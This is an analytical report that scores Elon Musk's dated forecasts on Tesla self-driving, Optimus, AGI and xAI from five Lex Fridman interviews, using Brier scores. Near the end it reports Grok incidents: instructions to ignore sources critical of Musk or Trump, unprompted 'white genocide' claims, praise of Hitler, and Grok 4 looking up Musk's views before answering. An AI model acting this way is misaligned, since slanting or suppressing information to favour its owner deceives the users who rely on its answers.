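# Elon Musk's forecasts on the Lex Fridman Podcast about self-driving, AGI and Neuralink, scored

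## The five interviews and the rules for scoring them

Elon Musk has run the electric-car maker Tesla since 2008. He also co-founded Neuralink, which makes implants that let a person control a computer with brain signals, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Between April 2019 and August 2024 he gave five long interviews to Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who hosts a podcast. Musk predicted when Teslas would drive themselves, how far AI would go and what brain implants would do, often giving a date.

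Enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Musk was forecasting the work of his own companies, so he knew more about the state of the software than any outsider, but he was also selling it. In the first interview he said that anyone buying a Tesla that day was buying "an appreciating asset" because of self-driving software that was still to come.

### The five conversations

| Episode | Date | Main subjects | Text |
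|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | April 2019 | Tesla's Autopilot and the road to full self-driving | Subtitles with speaker names; machine captions without |
| 49 | November 2019 | Neuralink, the dangers of AI, self-parking cars | Machine captions without speaker names |
| 252 | December 2021 | SpaceX, self-driving, Tesla's humanoid robot | Machine captions without speaker names |
| 400 | November 2023 | War, xAI and Grok, Autopilot | Human transcript |
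| 438 | August 2024 | Neuralink, xAI, robots | Human transcript |

Fridman (2019) explained in *Elon Musk* that Tesla's team offered him the first interview soon after his group at MIT released a paper on how well drivers stay alert while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He kept full control of the questions and said he had edited out nothing of substance.

Later conversations were friendlier and ranged more widely, and at the end of the fourth, Fridman thanked Musk for his friendship. In these later conversations, he never quoted one of Musk's earlier forecast dates and asked what had happened. The interviews contain many forecasts but little follow-up. Episode 438 was the longest podcast Fridman had made, but Musk appears only in the first hour and a half. The rest is with Neuralink staff and Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the company's implant.

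### How reliable the texts are

One wrong word in a transcript can change a verdict. Human transcribers produced Fridman's texts of the last two episodes, 400 and 438, both titled *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Both have timestamps, speaker names and a notice that they may contain errors, which they do. In episode 438, Musk complains that laws pile up until "everything becomes legal", where he plainly means "illegal". In the same transcript, Neuralink's first patient reaches "a bit per second", supposedly twice the world record. Musk probably said "eight bits per second", which sounds much the same.

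Episode 18 has two transcripts to compare. One is a set of subtitles with speaker names. The other is the machine captions for Fridman's *Elon Musk*, which don't separate the two speakers and contain some mishearings, such as "Turns out what you mean" for "Depends what you mean". The subtitles also contain errors, such as Musk putting a "boat" through a computer, where the captions correctly have "bolt".

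Words missing from the captions are a bigger problem for scoring than wrong ones. At one point Fridman asks whether engineers can defend neural networks against hackers' tricks, and in the next line he asks about the confidence behind "that answer". The answer is missing, presumably because it was a single word. Some of Musk's forecasts are hardly longer. When Fridman asked whether hundreds of millions of people would have Neuralinks within the next couple of decades, Musk's entire forecast was "Yeah, I do".

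This report uses machine captions for Fridman's second and third *Elon Musk* interviews, episodes 49 and 252. Both sets of captions repeat some passages by mistake, and a reader has to work out from context who is talking. That is easy enough where Fridman asks for a date and the next line gives one. The two texts of episode 18 agree on the substance of its most important forecast, which suggests that the captions are reasonably reliable for full sentences.

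### What counts, and when it falls due

This report counts every checkable claim Musk made in the five interviews about self-driving, Neuralink or artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work). A list of only his well-known missed dates could not give a success rate, because it would leave out the forecasts that came true. The report excludes his remarks on Mars, politics and the social network X.

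Each claim needs an event, a deadline and a verdict. The event is whatever Musk's words committed him to, which can take care to determine. In episode 252, Fridman asked when Tesla would solve Level 4, the level of automation at which a car drives itself within set conditions and needs no human ready to take over. Musk gave a date, then described an accident rate below the average human's, which is a different standard because a car could meet one without meeting the other.

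Deadlines follow the most generous natural reading. "Next year" runs to 31 December of the following calendar year, and "within the next year or two" runs for the full two years. If Musk gives two dates, the later one counts. A phrase such as "at least six months" sets a minimum. In episode 18, Musk used it for how long drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel, so the forecast doesn't promise autonomy in six months and would be false only if the requirement had ended sooner.

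The verdicts are these:

- **On time:** the event happened by the deadline.
- **Late:** it happened after the deadline.
- **Missed:** the deadline has passed and the event had still not happened by December 2026.
- **Open:** the claim is not yet due. Musk's remark in August 2024 that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years is an example.
- **Cannot be scored:** the claim has no usable date, or no event clear enough to check.

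Musk's statements about the future also differ in how firmly they commit him. In a dated forecast, he says something will happen by a time the reader can work out from the transcript. For example, he said of Level 4 that it was looking "quite likely that it will be next year". A target is a weaker commitment, because he states only what he hopes to achieve. When Fridman asked how fast the number of Neuralink patients would grow, Musk said "we're hoping to do 10 by the end of this year", and added that the pace depended partly on regulators. Missing a target is a failure to deliver, but a smaller prediction error than missing a dated forecast, so targets get a verdict but are tallied separately.

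Some claims are conditional and can be scored only once their condition is met. Musk thought that a lot of people would choose an implant "if it's extremely safe, and you can have superhuman abilities". Low demand is not evidence against him until implants meet both conditions.

The undated claims include some of his most confident. Asked in episode 18 about general intelligence, Musk said that a few key ideas were still missing, "but it's going to be upon us very quickly". Seven months later he told Fridman that the answer to whether AI would outthink people in every way was "unequivocally yes". Neither statement sets a date by which it could prove false. At the other extreme, Musk put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with AI at "above zero percent", and it is hard to think of a result that would contradict that.

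### Turning hedges into probabilities

Missing a date after saying "maybe" is a smaller error than missing it after saying "I'd be shocked". Scoring the difference requires numbers, but people disagree about what odds such words mean. In 1951, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they all agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

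In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed a fixed scale. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" or "likely" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" covered 40% to 60%, and "probably not" covered 20% to 40%. He declined to put odds on words like "may" and "might".

The table places four of Musk's hedges on Kent's scale. The fit is rough because Kent was writing for intelligence analysts choosing their words on paper, while Musk was speaking unscripted. The table's last two columns show the Brier score, a penalty that the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

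| Musk's words | What he was dating | Range | Scored at | Penalty if it fails | Penalty if it comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd be shocked if it's not" | Cars safer without human intervention | 87–99% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "quite likely" | Level 4 driving | 63–87% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| "maybe" | A Neuralink user beating a professional gamer | 40–60% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "If we're lucky" | The release of Grok 3 | 20–40% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

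"Quite likely" counts as 70%, a little below Kent's midpoint of 75%, to allow for the imprecision of speech. At 75%, the penalty for a failed forecast would be 0.56 instead of 0.49. "Maybe" counts as 50% because Kent gives no figure for words of that kind, and a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whether or not it comes true.

Some forecasts also contain several hedges, and the one nearest the date determines the score. Musk said of the professional gamer forecast that "we feel pretty confident that I think maybe within the next year or two" it would happen, so the score is based on "maybe". Using "pretty confident" instead would raise the claim to about 70%.

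### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − result)²

If a forecaster gives an event a 95% probability and it doesn't happen, the gap is 0.95 and the penalty is its square, about 0.90. The penalty would be 0.49 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%. Because the gap is squared, this rule penalizes confident errors heavily. Moving from 50% to 95% nearly doubles the stated probability but more than triples the penalty.

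The formula also gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect an average penalty of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 plus 0.3 × 0.49) if they say 70%. If they say 95% to sound sure, the expected penalty rises to about 0.27, and if they say 50%, it is 0.25.

Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, a useful benchmark. To beat it, someone who always says 95% has to be right about 73 times in 100, and someone who always says 70% has to be right more than 60 times. The benchmark also makes the exact numbers in the table matter somewhat less. Even at the bottom of its range, a failed "quite likely" scores 0.40 and a failed "I'd be shocked" scores 0.76, so both are worse than 0.25 on any reasonable reading of the words.

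Only dated forecasts go into the average. A missed target hedged with "if we're lucky" gets a penalty of only 0.09, so including a handful of those would make the overall score look too good. The average is still a rough measure, because the forecasts are few and they overlap. If self-driving software proves harder than Musk expected, several of his driving dates fail together.

### Musk's own account of his record

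Before episode 400, Fridman asked Grok what Musk had been wrong about, and it listed, company by company, dates that Musk had given and missed. When Fridman called these promises, Musk replied, "Promise is a strong word," and Fridman switched to "predicted".

Listeners never heard the list. When Fridman asked Grok the question again during the recording, it gave a different answer, about a tweet on Tesla's funding, the Cybertruck's windows and a quarrel with a British caver. Musk spent several minutes disputing parts of it, then offered a better criticism himself, saying, "I've been far too optimistic about autopilot." Fridman returned to the missed dates, and Musk agreed that he was "pathologically optimistic on schedule". The transcript records his next words as "But while I am sometimes late, I always [inaudible] in the end."

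The missing word is almost certainly "deliver" or something close to it. Fridman joked in reply, "Except with Uber Lilith", a video-game opponent Musk had admitted he could not yet beat. The joke makes sense only if Musk had just claimed that he always succeeds.

Musk knew about the bias but did not correct for it. About 17 minutes later, Fridman asked how long it would be before Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, could thread a needle by sight. "Maybe a year," Musk said, then reminded Fridman that he was optimistic on time but did not offer a longer estimate. Two years earlier, in episode 252, he had conceded that self-driving was "way harder" than he had expected, and a little later in that episode he forecast Level 4 for the following year.

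Musk's defence is also a forecast, but "in the end" sets no deadline, so a believer can always say that a missed forecast hasn't come true yet. The December 2026 cutoff makes the defence testable. If Musk is right about himself, most of his overdue forecasts should be scored "late" and very few "missed". Even if all of them were scored "late", the delays would still have hurt buyers, since anyone who bought a Tesla in 2019 for the autonomy Musk described has had the car age while they waited.

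## Full self-driving: what was forecast and what Tesla delivered

Those 2019 buyers paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's name for its most advanced driving software. In 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name, because the driver still has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake.

### Four meanings of one phrase

Musk used "full self-driving" for more than the product name. Sometimes he meant that a car's cameras and computer were good enough for self-driving, even if the software wasn't ready. At other times he meant software that has fewer accidents than a person, or a car that needs no supervisor.

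Engineers classify how much supervision a car needs on a 0-to-5 scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch constantly. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself and may alert the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within limits such as one city, and Level 5 has no such limits. The levels describe who is responsible, not how well the car drives, so FSD could go a month without a mistake and still be Level 2 if Tesla requires the driver to watch.

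The table scores each claim according to what Musk meant by it. Claims about the present are judged as of the date he made them. An undated claim counts as missed if Musk has since admitted that its premise was wrong. Only dated forecasts receive a Brier penalty.

| Episode | Claim | Due | Verdict | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Hands-on-wheel checks for at least six more months | Minimum only | On time | – |
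| 18 | Human intervention makes the car less safe | End of 2020 | Missed | 0.90 |
| 18 | Cars in production have the hardware for full self-driving | At once | Missed | – |
| 18 | A Tesla bought now will appreciate | Undated | Missed | – |
| 18 | Tesla's lead is "game, set, match" | At once | Missed | – |
| 49 | Only complex traffic lights and winding roads remain | At once | Missed | – |
| 49 | Autopilot is far safer than a person in stop-and-go traffic | At once | Cannot be scored | – |
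| 252 | Level 4 | End of 2022 | Late | 0.49 |
| 252 | Fewer accidents than the average human | End of 2022 | Cannot be scored | – |
| 252 | A decent prototype of the Optimus robot | End of 2022 | On time | 0.09 |
| 400 | Hardware 3 will drive better than a human | Undated | Missed | – |
| 400 | Optimus threads a needle by sight | November 2024 | Missed | 0.25 |

### The driver who was supposed to become unnecessary

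Musk's most confident driving forecast was that by the end of 2020, human intervention would make the car less safe. He told Fridman it would be like having an elevator operator work a lever by hand, which nobody would now prefer to pressing buttons.

In late 2020, as the deadline arrived, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its new software for city streets was a Level 2 system. A year later, in episode 252, Musk forecast that FSD's accident rate would fall below the average human's during 2022, so he evidently thought it had not yet done so. Owners still have to supervise FSD in December 2026, so Tesla presumably does not think that supervision causes accidents. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

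In April 2019, Musk forecast "at least" six more months of hands-on-wheel checks. Tesla relied mainly on sensing the driver's grip through the steering wheel until 2024, when it made a camera in the cabin the main check. Drivers could then let go of the wheel, but they still had to watch the road. The forecast was literally true, but a listener in 2019 would have expected the checks to end late that year or in 2020, because few people would give six months as the minimum for something they expected to take five years.

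In 2019, Fridman argued for using a camera to monitor the driver. Musk replied that monitoring makes sense only while a system is no more reliable than a human, and that the question would be moot "very soon". Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found that Autopilot's safeguards might not prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update with more prominent warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part.

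### Hardware 3 and the appreciating car

The computer Musk praised in episode 18 later became known as Hardware 3. He said that cars then in production would be able to drive themselves once Tesla improved the software, which it would update over the air. The computer had two identical chips so that it could keep working if one failed. Musk said that one chip could process video from every camera at full resolution and frame rate, with capacity left over.

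Tesla had made a similar promise in October 2016, when it announced that all its new cars had full self-driving hardware. Hardware 3 was the replacement for the Nvidia computer in those cars.

By November 2023 Musk was less enthusiastic about the Hardware 3 design. He told Fridman that the engineers had left out some basic functions, which the computer had to emulate, and that Hardware 4 fixed many of these omissions. He still thought a car with Hardware 3 would drive better than a human.

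Musk gave up on unsupervised driving with Hardware 3 in April 2026, and explained more at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), he said that the computer's effective memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory, is about one-eighth that of its successor, AI4. The designers had intended it to be one-third. Tesla's published figure for AI4 is 224 gigabytes a second. One-eighth of that is 28, about 40% of the 68 that Tesla had advertised for Hardware 3. Musk blamed a component that another company had designed.

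About four million cars have the Hardware 3 computer. Tesla had previously attributed its limits to self-driving needing more computing power than expected. Musk didn't say when the company found the flaw, so it is unclear whether he knew about it when he defended Hardware 3 in 2023. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reported that he raised the possibility of a discount on a new car for people who had bought FSD. Lambert's headline indicates that in October Tesla had skipped a shareholder question about upgrades.

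The flaw also undermines the claim that a Tesla bought in 2019 would appreciate. Musk reasoned that an autonomous car is worth five to ten times as much as an ordinary one, so the price would rise as the software improved. A 2019 car with its original computer can no longer gain value that way. Used Teslas rose in price in 2021 and 2022, but so did most used cars during the pandemic shortages, and prices then fell sharply. In January 2024 the rental company Hertz said it would sell about 20,000 electric cars, many of them Teslas, and wrote down their value by about $245 million.

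Nobody can test the five-to-ten multiple yet, because Tesla doesn't sell a car that owners can let drive unsupervised. The company says the Cybercab, a two-door car without pedals or a steering wheel, may reach customers by the end of 2026. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) objected that those customers would have no way to use it.

### Robotaxis reach Level 4

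Tesla eventually put cars on the road with nobody supervising from inside, but they were its own taxis. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys and an employee in each car. By late July 2026 the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor aboard, and by 3 September more than a million (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). In August 2026, Bonk described the progress as slow going in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

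This makes the Level 4 forecast more than three years late. A stricter reader could call it missed, since the conversation in episode 252 was about customers testing FSD in their own cars. The Brier penalty is 0.49 either way, because 2022 ended without a Level 4 Tesla.

By December 2026, Tesla's robotaxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced count cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The count doesn't show how many run unsupervised. Most of the vehicles are in Texas and Florida, which restrict autonomous vehicles less than other states do. Cybercabs operate in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles that month but didn't say whether the total included supervised driving. It published no crash figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't calculate a crash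 rate from it.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the obvious comparison. In April 2019, Fridman pointed out that almost all of the Level 4 cars being tested still had safety drivers. Musk then called the race "game, set, match", adding that he could be wrong but that Tesla appeared to be vastly ahead. His one good reason was that Tesla had about 400,000 cars collecting data, which he estimated gave it 99% of all the data from cars with similar sensors.

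Waymo nevertheless opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost five years before Tesla's first supervised taxi rides. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles. Kothari described Waymo as the US leader in paid driverless rides and cities served. The competition was clearly not settled in 2019, and Tesla may still overtake Waymo.

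### Why safety takes so long to prove

Musk's forecast that FSD would have fewer accidents than the average human in 2022 is harder to score than his Level 4 forecast. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with FSD than its robotaxis have, but those drivers prevent some of the crashes the software would have caused, so the accident rate reflects the person and the software together. The same problem affects Musk's November 2019 claim that Autopilot was already far safer than a person in stop-and-go traffic.

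Unsupervised miles would settle the question, but for deaths it takes a great many of them. Suppose that a fleet is exactly as dangerous as American drivers, at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance has to fall to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

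Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in 2016. The required mileage rises if even one death occurs during those miles, or if the safety standard is stricter. Musk told Fridman that regulators might want a car two or three times as safe as a person. Showing half the human death rate would take about 550 million death-free miles, and showing a third would take about 825 million.

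If all of Tesla's 10 million miles were unsupervised and without a death, they would give only about 10% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Even 200 million miles without a death, roughly Waymo's total, would give 89%.

In episode 18 Musk acknowledged that deaths are too rare to give a statistically significant answer, but said that crashes are far more common. He proposed measuring the chance of a crash first, then the chances of injury, permanent injury and death.

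The arithmetic supports him. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, the same formula requires only 1.6 million crash-free miles, not much more than Tesla's unsupervised total in September 2026. A real fleet will have some crashes and so need more miles, but Tesla could feasibly drive that many. If Tesla published every crash alongside its unsupervised miles, researchers could compare its record with human driving on similar roads.

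A low crash rate could make self-driving cars look less deadly than they are, because software might avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare, catastrophic mistake that a person wouldn't. Human drivers also leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes their crash rate look lower than it is.

### Why the dates slipped

In episode 252, Musk said that drivers were intervening less and less often to stop FSD from doing something dangerous. He based his Level 4 forecast on this trend, saying that if it continued, FSD would pass the average human driver in 2022.

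A falling intervention rate can make full self-driving seem much closer than it is. In a made-up example, drivers have to rescue the car once every 1,000 miles, compared with once every 100 miles a year earlier, a 90% drop in the intervention rate. But at the crash rate above, American drivers go about 500,000 miles between reported crashes. To match that, the software still has to become about 500 times more reliable, which means doubling its reliability nine times. That would take a little over two years if each doubling took three months, or nine years if each took a year.

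Tesla's director of Autopilot software, CJ Moore, told California regulators on a call in March 2021 that Musk's public statements about full autonomy did not match engineering reality, according to the officials' notes. The notes also record Tesla as saying that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and that higher levels of automation would require one or two million miles between driver interventions.

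The trend Musk was extrapolating was also unlikely to be smooth, because Tesla was about to rebuild the system. In episode 252 he said that Tesla's hand-written code for turning camera data into a map of nearby objects was "hitting a local maximum", meaning that further tuning would bring little improvement. Tesla would soon replace much of that code with neural networks, and Musk expected the new version to have problems at first. Tesla also had to redo its training to use raw data from the camera sensors.

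Musk had underestimated the remaining work before. In November 2019 he told Fridman that "complex traffic lights and very windy roads" were probably the two things left to solve. Two years later he conceded that the problem was harder than he had expected. The tasks he listed then included making the car remember children who had disappeared behind a truck and reducing unpredictable delays between the camera and the brakes.

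His confidence has since risen. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, he was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027, as Ehsan reported in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026). That forecast isn't scored here because he didn't make it in a Fridman interview. If it were scored and proved wrong, the penalty would be 0.98.

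### Was Musk late but right about the method?

Musk's defenders can argue that his engineering approach was right even though his dates were wrong. He said in episode 252 that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car should be able to drive with cameras and neural networks. Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and many engineers thought leaving out lidar was a mistake. Tesla's robotaxis now drive without lidar or a human supervisor on board.

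Cameras are also cheap, and Tesla's fleet grew from about a dozen robotaxis to more than 1,300 in 18 months. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla has also reached 10 million, but its count may include supervised miles.

The move from hand-written rules to learning has worked well too. Musk said in episode 400 that Tesla's network had learned to read signs from video without anyone teaching it to read.

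But Musk claimed that cameras and neural networks were "the only way," not just that they could work. That was already wrong, because Waymo had by then been using lidar to carry the public without drivers for more than a year. In 2019 Musk described a plan to upgrade customers' cars until they needed no driver, but Tesla has made its method work without supervision only in its own taxis, in a limited number of places.

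Waymo considers this plan misguided and has called turning a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until the climber gets there (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo has a competitor's reason to say this, but Tesla's record with customers' cars fits the description so far. The robotaxis show that a car can drive unsupervised with cameras alone, but not yet that it can do so as safely as a car with lidar. To show that, Tesla would have to publish its crash rate.

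### Optimus

Musk expected the same technology to run Optimus. He told Fridman in episode 400 that the car is "a robot on four wheels" and that what Tesla learned from driving would apply to Optimus too.

Musk's first Optimus forecast came true. In December 2021 he said that Tesla would "probably" have a decent prototype towards the end of 2022, and in September 2022 a prototype walked on stage and waved. "Decent" is a low standard, and a robot that walks unaided meets it. "Probably" counts as 70%, like "quite likely", so the penalty is 0.09.

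Threading a needle was a much harder test. Musk said Optimus would be able to do it in "maybe a year", a period that ended in November 2024, but Tesla has not shown the robot threading a needle by sight. Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024, but people were controlling them remotely.

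## AGI and xAI's mission to "understand the universe"

In episode 400, Musk told Fridman that Tesla's driving software and chatbots were "both headed towards AGI". He didn't give a date for AGI in any of the five interviews.

Musk set no deadline in his two remarks from 2019, that AGI would arrive "very quickly" and that AI would "unequivocally" outthink people in every way. In episode 252, he came closest to setting one when he told Fridman that work would become optional "many years in the future". When asked in episode 438 whether xAI might build AGI, he said "It's possible" and asked for a definition.

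When Fridman suggested an AI smarter than the entire human species, Musk called that superintelligence and described a lower threshold at which AI is "smarter than any single human". He said surpassing all humans together is far harder because the AI would be competing with eight billion people who also have computers, but he expected it to happen "at a certain point".

The table scores his claims about AI and xAI. An undated claim counts as on time once it has come true.

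| Episode | Claim | Due | Verdict | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | AGI will arrive "very quickly" | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
| 18 | AI will be able to make people fall in love with it | Undated | On time | – |
| 49 | AI will outthink people in every way | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
| 400 | Chatbots' errors add up token by token | At once | On time | – |
| 400 | AI models will need far less computing power | Undated | On time | – |
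| 400 | xAI's computing power will double every couple of months | "Next several months" | On time | – |
| 400 | Transformers, not chips, will hold AI back | November 2024 | Late | 0.49 |
| 400 | Electricity shortages | November 2025 | On time | 0.09 |
| 400 | Open-sourcing after perhaps six months (target) | May 2024 | On time | – |
| 438 | Grok 3 released (target) | End of 2024 | Late | – |
| 438 | Grok 3 is state of the art (target) | On release | On time | – |
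| 438 | Without the most training compute, "your AI will be worse" | General rule | Missed | – |
| 438 | AI will be smarter than all humans combined | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |

The claim about love came true early. In 2023, when the companion app Replika restricted sexual conversations, some users grieved for chatbots they regarded as partners. The claim about efficiency has also held up. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the smallest model to score above 60% on a common test of general knowledge had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

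### The AGI dates he gave elsewhere

Musk has made more specific forecasts outside the podcast. If AGI means an AI smarter than any single person across all intellectual work, two of the dates he predicted for it have passed.

In July 2020 Musk told Maureen Dowd of the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Both forecasts were wrong. The best models of December 2026 are better than almost everyone at much of mathematics and programming, but they still fail some visual questions that most people find easy, and their open-ended research falls short of a good professional's. If "probably" is taken to mean 70%, the second forecast would get a penalty of 0.49. It would score much better under a looser definition of "smarter", such as beating most people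 at written exams.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. That forecast is still open. None of these three counts towards his average.

### The new-physics test

In episode 400, Fridman asked whether AI might unify general relativity and quantum mechanics. Musk replied that if an AI "cannot figure out new physics", it is clearly not equal to humans, because humans have done it.

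An AI could pass this test without being AGI, since it might be brilliant at physics and poor at other work. Hardly anyone has discovered new physics, so an AI that failed the test could still be smarter than nearly every person.

The result depends on what counts as new physics. The easiest standard to meet is a calculation using known laws that nobody has done before. A harder one is a general result that physicists didn't know followed from those laws, and the hardest is a new law that experiments confirm.

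Current models can do new calculations, and in February 2026 one helped derive a general result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It was working with Alfredo Guevara and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Physicists had generally presumed that one type of gluon interaction could not happen in the simplest approximation. The team found an exception when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, and calculated the interaction by hand for up to six gluons.

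OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the physicists' long expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours producing a proof, which the physicists checked. This was new knowledge, but it followed from the existing theory of gluons, and people had chosen the question. The alignment requires momenta that no real particle has, so a collider can't test the formula directly.

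Machine learning has come closer to finding a new law in a narrower setting. In 2025, physicists at Emory University trained a neural network on the movements of particles in a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with specks floating in it. The network inferred the forces between the particles with more than 99% accuracy, and its results contradicted a standard assumption about how a particle's charge depends on its size. However, the physicists had built the network for this one problem, and they interpreted the results themselves.

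Musk's own statements support using the strictest standard. He told Fridman that any conclusion has to be tested against the real world because "Reality is the ultimate judge". He also distinguished physics, which discovers rules that already exist, from engineering, which uses them to invent things. So an AI-designed instrument wouldn't meet that standard, nor would a mathematical proof, even of a famous theorem.

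AI has not met that standard, because no general-purpose AI has proposed a fundamental law that experiments then confirmed. Even if one proposed such a law, confirmation might take decades. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012.

Musk expects a much quicker result. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that Grok might discover new physics in 2026 and would almost certainly do so within two years, which gives him until July 2027. Kent put "almost certain" at 93%, so the penalty would be 0.86 if Grok fails.

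### Do errors add up?

Musk also raised a problem with the chatbots of 2023. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and he told Fridman that small errors accumulate until the text "doesn't make any sense".

The arithmetic can be brutal. Suppose each step of an argument has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. The chance of completing 300 steps without an error is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

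But that assumes the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects 95% of them, the error rate per step falls to 0.05%, and the chance of a sound argument rises to about 86%. Musk suggested this remedy himself, comparing it to an author revising a finished draft until it is coherent.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work roughly this way. They write out long reasoning before answering, and training rewards them for reaching correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's score on a US mathematics competition for school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it began going back over its own work.

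Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, so working this way was less of a barrier than Musk implied. He was right about what was wrong with the models of 2023, and his proposed fix was a good guess about what would come next.

### Can anyone score "understand the universe"?

Musk said xAI's mission was to "understand the universe". He had expressed the idea before the company existed, telling Fridman in episode 252 that expanding consciousness, including "silicon consciousness", would help people learn what questions to ask about the universe.

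The mission has no deadline, and no discovery would complete it, so it cannot be scored, but scientific results are one way to measure progress. In January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine, reported that a test version of Grok had found a formula that improved on his published bound. This is a useful contribution to mathematics, but Grok has so far made no comparable discovery in physics.

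Factual reliability is easier to measure. Musk told Fridman that xAI wanted to minimize how often Grok was "confidently wrong". In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. Grok 3 got 94% of its answers wrong, the worst result of the eight. The test covered only citations, and the model is now old. In November 2025, xAI said that in its own test, Grok 4.1 gave false information in about 4% of its answers to a sample of real factual questions, down from 12% for an earlier model.

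In episode 438, Musk also told Fridman that the winning AI should be "maximum truth seeking" and that nobody should force it to lie for any reason. He worried about AI that companies had programmed to lie "even in small ways".

xAI has broken that standard at least once. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok 3's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. Whoever was responsible, the instruction hid evidence about the company's owner.

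In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorized change and started publishing Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologized, saying outdated instructions had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Days later, people noticed that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company, and changed the model's instructions.

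The Hitler posts look more like a loss of control than a deliberate lie. Publishing Grok's instructions was an improvement, because outsiders can now check them for crude interference. They still can't see how xAI's choice of training data and rewards affects its views.

An exchange in episode 400 shows why "truth-seeking" is hard to define. Musk objected to Grok's account of his 2018 tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and told Fridman that xAI should train Grok on court decisions instead of press reports. The jury found him not liable, but the judge had ruled before the trial that the tweet was false. A model trained on the full court record therefore wouldn't simply take Musk's side.

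xAI's corporate position has also changed. It began as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider its social purpose as well as its profits, but gave up that status by May 2024. It merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026.

### Grok 3 and open-sourcing

Musk told Fridman that Grok 3 would "hopefully" be ready by the end of 2024, "if we're lucky". xAI released it on 17 February 2025, seven weeks late. The delay was small by Musk's standards, and he had hedged the forecast heavily.

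He also hoped that Grok 3 would be state of the art, but admitted that xAI might fail. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models' answers. OpenAI staff objected that xAI's charts left out one of the best results for OpenAI's model. Grok 3 was among the best models at its release, which is enough to meet such a loose target, but its lead was brief.

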